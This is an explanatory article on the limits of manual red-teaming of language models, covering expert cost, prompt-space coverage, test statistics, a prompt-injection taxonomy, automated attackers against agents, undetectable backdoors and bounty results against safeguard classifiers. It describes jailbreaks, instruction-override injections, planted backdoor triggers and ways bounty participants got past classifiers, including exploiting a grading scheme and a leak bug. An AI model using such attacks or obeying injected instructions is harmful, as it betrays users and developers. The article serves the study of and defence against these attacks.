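# The limits of manual red-teaming: expert time and coverage of possible prompts

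## Manual red-teaming and the two limits in question

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find faults before others do. The term comes from the military. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes how, by the 1960s, the US armed forces used it for exercises in which a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI developers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In manual red-teaming, people write each prompt and read each reply. According to Anthropic's summary, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, developers use the results to decide which faults to repair first and as training data for safer models.

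People who doubt that manual red-teaming can keep up usually give two reasons: it takes too much expert time, and testers try only prompts that make sense to them, so they miss odd inputs that work as well or better. Most evidence for one reason does not support the other.

### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that continues text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Most chatbots pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next, which makes them harder to test.

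A program that continues any text will also continue a request for something dangerous, so developers train models to refuse some requests. In a common method, people compare or rate replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Those human judgements vary and contain errors, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and rewording a request may be enough to get past it. The risks have grown as models have improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

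A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a set. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, and these divert the model from the user's task. For instance, when a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, one message might contain an instruction to upload private files to a stranger's server. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

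Refusal training is rarely the only barrier. Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or replies and blocks harmful ones. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the general strategy as defence in depth: developers layer safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safeguards in the model, such as refusals, from safeguards in the system around it. This distinction affects what a red team can find, because a prompt that defeats the model alone may still fail against the finished product if a classifier blocks the reply.

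### A manual session, step by step

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models, whether by people or programs, as a loop of four steps: propose a prompt, score the result, select what looks promising, and update the approach.

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, and the owner hires a tester to see whether customers can get around the rule. The tester first asks who the murderer is, then asks again in rhyming verse. The chatbot declines both times. Next she asks for a school study guide to the last chapter. The chatbot writes a page about guilt and remorse that doesn't name the murderer but mentions "the doctor's confession". She counts this as a partial success, so she drops the verse and keeps the study guide approach. When she then asks for a model exam answer on why the doctor confessed, the chatbot gives the whole solution.

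She still does not know whether she has found a fault, because the chatbot may have made up the confession, and she can only tell if she knows the book. If the solution is right, she will want to know whether the exam question works on just one novel or on most of the shop's stock. If it works on most of the stock, it would be a universal jailbreak, which is much more serious for the owner. Finally, she has to write down what she did and found so that someone else can reproduce it.

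Typing prompts is a small part of this, and the same seems to hold in real work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose jobs involve red-teaming. One safety researcher described a working day that starts with reading about new AI techniques and possible threats, then moves on to meetings, writing test plans and setting up test environments. The attacks come only after that, and are followed by analysis, a report, and suggested repairs for other departments. Developing ideas takes up much of the skilled time before the attacks. For the record made afterwards, Ahmad and colleagues list the prompt and its reply, the type of fault, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level.

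Expertise is hardest to replace when judging a model's replies. The bookshop example needs someone who has read the novel, and a test for help with weapons needs someone who knows the science. A harmful-sounding reply may be wrong or useless, and Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* explains that real harm often requires many accurate pieces of information put together. Anthropic says experts in one such field must collectively spend 100 hours or more with a model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists a further limit of red-teaming, which is that people need to know more to judge the risk of a model's output as the model gets better at reasoning about a specialised subject.

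Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version of a model can become obsolete once the system gains new abilities or safeguards. If the bookshop switches to a newer model, the exam question may stop working, and the rhyming verse that failed before may succeed. The tester's notes save her some thinking, but she has to run the prompts again and judge the new replies.

An exercise's design determines how much of this it can fit in. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some gave one person the whole job, while others divided prompting, judging and reporting among different people, which would let an organiser save the scarcest experts for the judging.

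### Automated and mixed methods, and what an attacker can see

An automated attacker is a program or AI model that writes, tests and revises attack prompts without a person at each step. Usually another model scores the replies. The attacker follows the same loop as the bookshop tester, but it can repeat it thousands of times overnight. People still have to write the attacker's instructions and check the scoring. When Feffer, Qian and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks with varied instructions, features such as the instructions' length and whether they included examples predicted how often the attacks worked. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a weakness in the automatic scorer.

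Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a form of mixed red-teaming, which divides the work between experts and a language model. The experts first describe a threat and improvise ways to probe the model for it. As they learn what works, they settle on a standard set of inputs, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations in a fraction of the time. The bookshop tester would contribute the exam question, and a model would reword it for every title on the shelves. This would cover many more prompts than she could write alone, but all of them would be variations on her original idea.

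Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access lets them see a model's internal numbers. A program can use these to calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would raise or lower the chance of a particular output. Black-box access shows only the replies. Nasr and colleagues also include an intermediate level, where the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. A person can do little with billions of internal numbers, so manual red-teaming is in practice a black-box attack, even when the tester works for the developer. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that he has optimisation algorithms generate the prompts when he has white-box access. A comparison between people and a white-box program therefore reflects the difference in access as well as the difference between human and automated search.

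How much red-teamers find also depends on which version they test. Ahmad and colleagues describe campaigns on early models with no safeguards, on models with refusals only, and on finished products. Any red-teamer will tend to find more problems in an hour with an early model than in an hour with a finished product.

### The cost claim and the coverage claim

Both claims go back to the first work on automated red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) justified their method by arguing that paying people to write tests is expensive, which limits the number and variety of tests. They wanted tests in well-formed language and excluded nonsense strings. The claim that people overlook attacks because of how they think, however much time they have, goes beyond this argument about expense. More recent writing tends not to separate the two.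 *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the need for skilled labour, slow execution and overlooked lines of attack side by side, and proposes automation as the solution to all three. *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced OpenAI's automated attacker, called human red-teaming time-intensive and hard to scale.

The claim about expert time concerns the hours and money spent per fault found. If the bookshop tester works for thirty hours and finds three faults, the average is ten hours per fault. Only distinct faults count, so a hundred rewordings of the exam question are one fault if a single repair stops them all. The total time also matters, because a team that needs two months per model falls behind a developer that updates every month, even if each fault takes little time and money to find.

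The coverage claim concerns attacks people never think to try. Coverage is the share of possible attacks that a test has examined, and one can count it by individual prompts or by types of attack. Coverage of individual prompts is always close to zero, since no tester or program can try more than a tiny fraction of what a user might type. The claim matters more for types of attack. A tester who writes forty sensible prompts may have covered role-play, false pretexts and appeals to authority, and still have no chance of finding a string of disconnected word fragments that happens to stop the model from refusing. Such a string is an unnatural prompt, one that a person would be unlikely to write, whether it is unreadable or merely odd. A handwritten prompt is one that a person composed in ordinary language.

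Either claim could be true without the other. A few specialists might be slow and expensive but able, given a year, to find every type of attack that any method can find. Then only the cost claim would be true, and the remedy would be more money or better tools. A public contest might draw thousands of volunteers who cost the organiser almost nothing per fault found but write only sentences that make sense, so they may miss attacks that use meaningless text. The cost claim would then be false, but the coverage claim might still be true. Doubling the number of volunteers would not help, and the organiser would need a different kind of search.

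In practice, the two limits are often hard to tell apart. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure concentrated on the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. The shortage of time seems to have caused this gap in coverage. A gap can also come from the brief, since testers told to look for one kind of harm will mostly report that kind. If a gap closes when the same people are given more time and a wider brief, a lack of imagination did not cause it.

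The most useful evidence on the cost claim is a record of the hours, pay and number of distinct faults found in manual red-teaming, alongside the same figures for an automated attacker on the same target. The automated attacker's costs should include computing, the work of building it and the time people spend checking its results. Such records are scarce. In the six exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined, organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what their expert teams cost.

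An attack success rate may be the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which an attack works, so it is useful only if one knows which is meant. A scenario is one test case with a fixed target system and a fixed harmful goal. Help Net Security reports a success rate of about 50% for prompt injections when attackers have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, and the success rate per attempt would be just under 7%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the two rates can differ. The number of queries, meaning prompts sent to the target model, matters for the same reason.

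The coverage claim needs evidence about which attacks people miss, and the total number of successful attacks doesn't show this. If people and a program each break half the scenarios in a test, they may have broken the same half or opposite halves. Attacks that outsiders discover after a red team has finished are informative if we can tell whether the team lacked the idea or only the time. Trials of unnatural prompts on models that have withstood handwritten ones are also informative. The effect of later training matters too, because if training a model against handwritten attacks also makes it resist unnatural ones, people can overlook many prompts with little loss of safety.

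## How large the space of prompts is and what a sample can show

The number of possible prompts, often the first argument for the coverage claim, is easy to calculate but proves less than one might expect.

### Counting the strings

A prompt of 20 tokens is roughly one ordinary sentence. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each position can hold any of them, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible prompts of exactly that length. The number grows very quickly with longer prompts and larger vocabularies. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give a figure of about 10²⁵⁰ for 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

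Very few of these strings are readable. To estimate how many, assume that English carries about 4.5 bits of information per token. This figure, like the vocabulary size, is a working assumption. It means that a writer partway through a sentence has, on average, the equivalent of about 23 equally likely ways to continue (2 to the power 4.5), while a program that picks tokens at random has 32,000. Twenty tokens then carry 90 bits, which gives 2⁹⁰ readable prompts, or about 10²⁷. That is about 10⁻⁶³ of all the strings. The share would still be tiny at 3 bits per token (about 10⁻⁷²) or at 6 bits (about 10⁻⁵⁴).

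Testers who write only readable prompts miss almost all possible prompts, but so does any computer program. A program that sent a million prompts a second for a year would try about 3 × 10¹³ strings, a negligible share even of the readable ones.

The size of the space matters much less than how common working attacks are. If one string in a hundred worked, 300 random tries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the space held a million strings or 10⁹⁰. Even very rare attacks can be numerous. If only one unreadable string in 10⁵⁰ were a working jailbreak, a space of 10⁹⁰ such strings would contain 10⁴⁰ jailbreaks, far more than all the readable prompts put together, yet random guessing would almost certainly never find one. So even if nearly all jailbreaks were gibberish, a tester could safely ignore gibberish unless attackers had a way to find the strings that work.

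Feedback can provide that guidance. Imagine a combination lock with 20 dials and 32,000 settings on each. A thief who can only try the handle needs up to about 10⁹⁰ attempts. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 640,000 attempts (20 × 32,000). Language models don't give such clear feedback, but a program with white-box access can get similar hints from gradients. People get hints from the replies, as the bookshop tester did when the chatbot mentioned the doctor's confession. They also start with a good idea of which sentences are worth trying.

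Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public prompt-injection contests succeeded. They see this low rate as consistent with their view that working attacks are sparse. But 2% is a high rate for a space this large, and because the submissions were guided attempts, it doesn't measure how common attacks are among random strings.

### What a clean test establishes

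Developers often report that testing produced no harmful replies, which puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If each test has the same independent chance *p* of a failure, the chance of none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to red-teaming. After 10,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That still allows nearly 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

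The rarer a harm is, the less a clean test result shows about it. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that failed on 1% of such prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that failed once in 1,000 prompts would pass 59% of the time, and one that failed once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to test for common harms. Kaur concludes that no fixed test set of feasible size can certify a model against the rarest harms, and that developers need another kind of evidence for those.

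These calculations assume that prompts are independent, which is rarely true of test sets. If the prompts come in families of 25 built on the same template, and results within a family have a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. A similar reduction applies to the machine-written variations in Anthropic's mixed method.

The bound fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, because it holds only for inputs that come from the same source as the tests. Suppose the bookshop's owner checks 10,000 questions from ordinary customers and finds that the chatbot gave away no endings. The failure rate for ordinary customers is then probably below 0.03%. But a customer who knows about the exam question may get the solution nearly every time, and can ask it repeatedly. Kaur explains that, in general, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on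 failures in real use unless one can assume something about how the test inputs relate to the real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

By Kaur's reckoning, an expert red-teaming by hand who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. One trial can still provide strong evidence. If a team that would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful reply to provide as much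 evidence.

The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To measure the real figures, an organiser would have to test the team on models known to have the fault and on models known to be acceptable. Laboratories routinely build models with known faults, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their testers find those faults. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret an expert team's failure to find anything.

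### Estimating what a test has missed

The Good–Turing estimate uses the results of a test to estimate the chance that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published it and credited it to Alan Turing. The formula is *s*/*n*, where *s* is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. If many types appeared only once, there are probably others that could easily have appeared but didn't.

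Suppose the bookshop's testers make 500 attempts, of which 40 succeed. Of these, 18 use role-play, 12 use a false pretext, five ask for study materials and two use a foreign language. The other three are each the only one of their type. With *s* = 3 and *n* = 500, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is about 0.6%, or roughly one in 170.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to ordinary software to estimate the share of users who will meet a fault that beta testing missed. They describe *s*/*n* as a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common faults and 50 user reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But the estimate was below the true figure in 43% of the simulated samples,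 so a single test can easily give an estimate that is too low.

Red teams would find the formula's conditions hard to meet. It requires independent attempts from an unchanging source, but testers learn as they go. It also requires a count of every success. A report that enters each fault only once is useless for this purpose, because every type appears exactly once and the formula gives 100%. The result also depends on how finely one sorts the types.

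Even under ideal conditions, the estimate applies only to the same searchers working in the same way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzing, in which a program feeds software automatically generated inputs. The formula estimates what that program is likely to find next, which may have little to do with what users will encounter. If the bookshop's testers continued until every type they had found had appeared at least twice, the owner would have good reason to think they had run out of new ideas, but a stranger, or a program that assembles word fragments, might still find a new type within an hour.

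In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from prompts that did not work. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each prompt in a small test and use the highest values to predict the highest value among many more prompts.

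For example, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous prompt might have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the tenth most dangerous a 1 in 1,000 chance. One prompt in 100 is then at least as dangerous as the tenth, and one in 1,000 is as dangerous as the top one. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore raises the highest expected chance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², which shrinks the exponent by a third, from −3 to −2. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should then produce the harmful answer about 1 time in 20, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 time in 8. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values of this chance, *p*, on the scale −log(−log *p*), where the pattern is a straight line.

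Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is worse than being too high because it gives a developer false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

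Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than measuring the probability of any useful answer. The small and large sets of prompts came from the same generator, and no prompt depended on the model's earlier replies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt and leave that case for later work.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when a rare kind of input appears in real use but not in the smaller test, because the line then describes only the kinds of input in the test. This is a serious weakness for manual red-teaming, because a forecast from handwritten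 prompts can't account for the kinds of prompt that nobody wrote, and the coverage claim is about those kinds.

Small samples can also mislead by chance. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) compared a model's most toxic replies with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, a measure of how quickly replies become rarer as they get more toxic differed markedly between the two conditions. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about thirty times smaller.

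*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for measuring rare replies with fewer samples per prompt. Researchers sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for the difference from the original, but someone still has to supply the prompts. Searching for bad prompts finds extreme failures but doesn't show how probable they are in ordinary use, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

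### Coverage by type of attack

To cover types of attack, a red team first needs a list of them. In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a list of prompt injection attacks. It sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the text's topic, its goal or how it reaches the model. The list has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 narrower forms.

They then labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen published benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The table shows the share of templates in each class, and a template can belong to several classes.

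| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to ignore earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system message | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | An instruction in cipher | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the user's boss | 29% | 67% |
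| Scenario framing | The situation | A fictional world with different rules | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | A ban on refusing | 8% | 12% |

People in the contest disguised their wording in 69% of templates, which counts against the simplest version of the coverage claim, that people write only plain sentences. The benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences for AI agents look narrower. They contain only two to four of the six classes, so a defence can score well on one of them without being tested against the other classes.

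A class of attacks can seem covered when most of it is untested. Obfuscation, for example, includes translating an instruction, writing it in cipher, and adding a meaningless string that a program has optimised. A tester who tries only a cipher can mark obfuscation as covered without testing any of the meaningless strings. A list of individual techniques would show this gap, so it is more useful than a list of classes for judging a claim of coverage.

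Damianakis and Psounis suggest that attacks built in the same way may lie close together, so a team could find one that works and search near it. Their evidence is mixed. When they had a program group the benchmark templates by construction, agreement with their labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. But the program almost never grouped templates from different benchmarks together, even when the templates used identical techniques. They also have not tested whether a search guided by the classes finds more attacks than an unguided one.

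*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of types to steer an automated attacker against AI agents such as OpenClaw. These agents keep memory and instruction files between sessions, so an instruction planted in one session can affect later ones. The grid crosses nine kinds of harm, such as stealing passwords or destroying data, with twelve attack strategies, which makes 108 pairings. Without guidance, the language model that generates the attacks tends to return to a few familiar pairings, much as people do. The system therefore keeps a tally of what it has collected and directs the model to the neglected pairings.

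With this steering, the first 500 successful attacks covered all nine harms and all twelve strategies. They filled more than 95 pairings of harm and strategy for attacks that begin with an instruction already planted in the agent's files, and more than 65 for attacks that have to plant it. After 1,500 generated samples, 46% of the first type and 20% of the second had worked in a trial run. Generation cost at most $0.10 on average per successful sample, not counting the researchers' work in building the system and defining the grid. Even a full grid would show only that the attacker had tried every pairing the researchers thought of.

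Li and colleagues' results show how much a measured success rate depends on the choice of tests. In two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 1% of the attacks worked against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Li and colleagues ran the same two models in OpenClaw on 150 of their own cases, which test whether an attacker can plant an instruction, 65% and 62% of the attacks worked. Part of the gap exists because they selected cases in which the attack had already worked on a trial agent. Even so, someone who saw only the older benchmarks would have thought these models almost immune.

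### Triggers that no efficient search can find

In the worst case, a model has triggers that nobody but its developer can find in any practical amount of time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can build such a model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the program's decision when an application contains a secret trigger. It can then sell applicants a tiny change that guarantees approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

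The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which computers use to check, for instance, that a software update comes from its real maker. A secret key produces the signatures, and a public key can only check them. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the company gives the loan program a signature checker that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its possible signature. Practically no honest application contains a valid signature, so the program normally behaves as the bank expects. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find a trigger.

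The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find even one application on which the altered program and the original disagree. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result applies to both people and programs, even if they have white-box access. Seeing some triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones either.

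An inspector who reads the altered program might still notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction, for two simple kinds of network, in which no efficient test can tell whether a backdoor exists, even with the training data and all the model's internal numbers. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), that construction covers only single-layer networks, and a later extension to language models depends on a still impractical method of disguising programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers deeper networks and a stronger form of undetectability.

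An attacker who can only tamper with training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, as most backdoors in research on language models do. If training can teach the model to recognise the triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn to recognise them too. If the pattern is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not learn to recognise. However, the defender first needs examples of triggers. Kaneko mentions red-teaming as one source of them, but the proof does not make the first trigger any easier to find.

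Most faults that red teams look for are accidents of training, and people find them all the time, so they cannot all be as well hidden as a signature. Theory cannot show that people are worse than programs at finding such faults, because that would require knowing which attacks work on a given model and how likely a person or a program is to try each one. Suppose the exam question and one particular string of word fragments both work on the bookshop's chatbot. A person will probably find the exam question, and a program with access to gradients may find the string. The number of possible strings does not affect whether the person or the program finds more faults, or which fault a real attacker would use.

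## What manual red-teaming costs: campaign records and interviews

Several organisations have published at least part of the record of their own campaigns, so we can estimate how much skilled time it takes to find a fault. Most of these campaigns targeted heavily defended models, so they probably show manual red-teaming at its most time-consuming.

### The published records

The oldest large record comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2022 on 324 crowdworkers it had paid to hold short conversations with chatbots and make them say harmful things. All but 17 came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a little money. The chatbots were easy targets by today's standards. Nearly half the conversations were with a model whose only safeguard was a prompt containing 14 examples of good behaviour.

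Anthropic's later campaigns tested its Constitutional Classifiers, safeguard classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that offered outsiders payment for reporting faults in a prototype. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's web page of the same title (2025) adds the results of a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, which used eight questions about chemical weapons.

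*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties against four more designs, the last of which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants again had eight questions. An attack counted as a serious fault if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer of a model without safeguards. In the table below, a serious fault is universal if it got such answers to all eight.

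The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports how long the institute took to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to a 2026 model. The last row gives the hours of an external bounty on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, also from 2026, as the cybersecurity site HEAL Security relays them.

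| Campaign | People | Hours | Prompts | Pay or prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | at most about 3,900 | 38,961 conversations | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations | Workers reported success in about 35% |
| Classifier prototype | 183 | about 4,720 | – | $95,000 in total | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 | over 300,000 | $55,000 in total | One universal jailbreak |
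| Older design with two classifiers | – | – | 695,000 | top prize $25,000 or more | 13 serious faults, four of them universal |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and reply together | – | – | 226,000 | top prize $25,000 or more | Two serious faults, one of them universal |
| Two-stage design | – | – | 569,000 | top prize $35,000 | Five serious faults, none universal |
| Final design | – | about 1,736 | 198,000 | top prize $35,000 | One serious fault, not universal |
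| UK institute, earlier model | – | 10 minutes | – | – | One universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, later model | – | over 7 | – | – | One universal jailbreak |
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | – | 6 | – | – | One universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 bounty | – | over 1,000 | – | – | No universal jailbreak |

The UK institute's rows show the hours taken to achieve one successful attack. The other rows show the total hours for everyone who took part, including those who found nothing. The crowdworkers' total is calculated from Anthropic's finding that they could complete at least ten conversations an hour.

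### Cheap attempts

At Mechanical Turk rates, the 38,961 conversations from 2022 would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000. The workers thought they had succeeded in about 35% of them, so each success would have cost roughly $4 to $5.50. Manual red-teaming would be very cheap if every success exposed a different fault.

Many of the attacks were not distinct. Anthropic found that some workers asked for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. Paying by the task rewards this, because reusing a template is faster than thinking of something new. About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so most of the collection reflects the ideas of a small share of the workers.

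It was also unclear which attacks had succeeded. Anthropic had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate the attack on the same five-point scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker's rating was excluded. Those reviews covered about 3% of the data. Having three people review every conversation would have required about 117,000 readings, so careful judging could easily have taken more time than the attacks.

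Despite the low price per conversation, Anthropic described fully manual red-teaming by crowdworkers as "expensive (and possibly slow)" at scale. It left a comparison with automated methods for future work.

### From hours to money

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the older classifier design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour for a skilled tester, each jailbreak cost $2,700. The single-classifier design had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours, or $10,000 at the same rate.

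Those sums leave out the time spent by everyone who tried and failed. In the campaign against the final design, participants sent about 114 prompts an hour. At that pace, the 695,000 prompts sent against the older design would have taken about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours and $150,000 for each of the four universal jailbreaks. That is more than fifty times the cost based on the finders' hours alone.

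An organiser who hires a team by the hour will pay closer to the higher price, because unsuccessful testers must be paid too. The lower price would be possible if the organiser knew in advance which testers would succeed. Prizes shift the risk of failure to the participants. The public demonstration took about 3,700 hours of their time, worth $370,000 at the assumed rate, but Anthropic paid out only $55,000, or about $15 an hour.

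The bounty on the prototype paid about $20 an hour, the same rate Anthropic paid freelancers in 2022 to make chatbots say offensive things. Its participants included university professors and experienced red-teamers. Some presumably took part out of interest or for their reputation, and a company could hardly rely on that for routine tests of every new model. The prize money also doesn't cover the organiser's work, such as choosing participants from 800 applicants and marking reports.

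Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short periods and counting every period in which a participant used the system. They then calibrated the results against a survey in which participants reported their hours. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the prizes may have come to between $13 and $29 an hour. They warn that the estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

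Not all of this work was strictly manual. A rate of 114 prompts an hour means one every 32 seconds, which is very fast for someone who composes each prompt and reads each reply. Participants probably sent some prompts repeatedly or used scripts. Sharma and colleagues also learned from their survey that some had used other language models to develop attacks. Getting the same results without such help would presumably take more time.

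### Why hours without a jailbreak are hard to interpret

The bounty on the prototype produced 113 reports and no universal jailbreak, but participants found ways to get harmful information. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. No report matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions.

Many of the best reports came from participants who exploited the marking scheme. Some reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long replies that happened to mention enough of the items on the scheme. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, although a real attacker could have used the same error.

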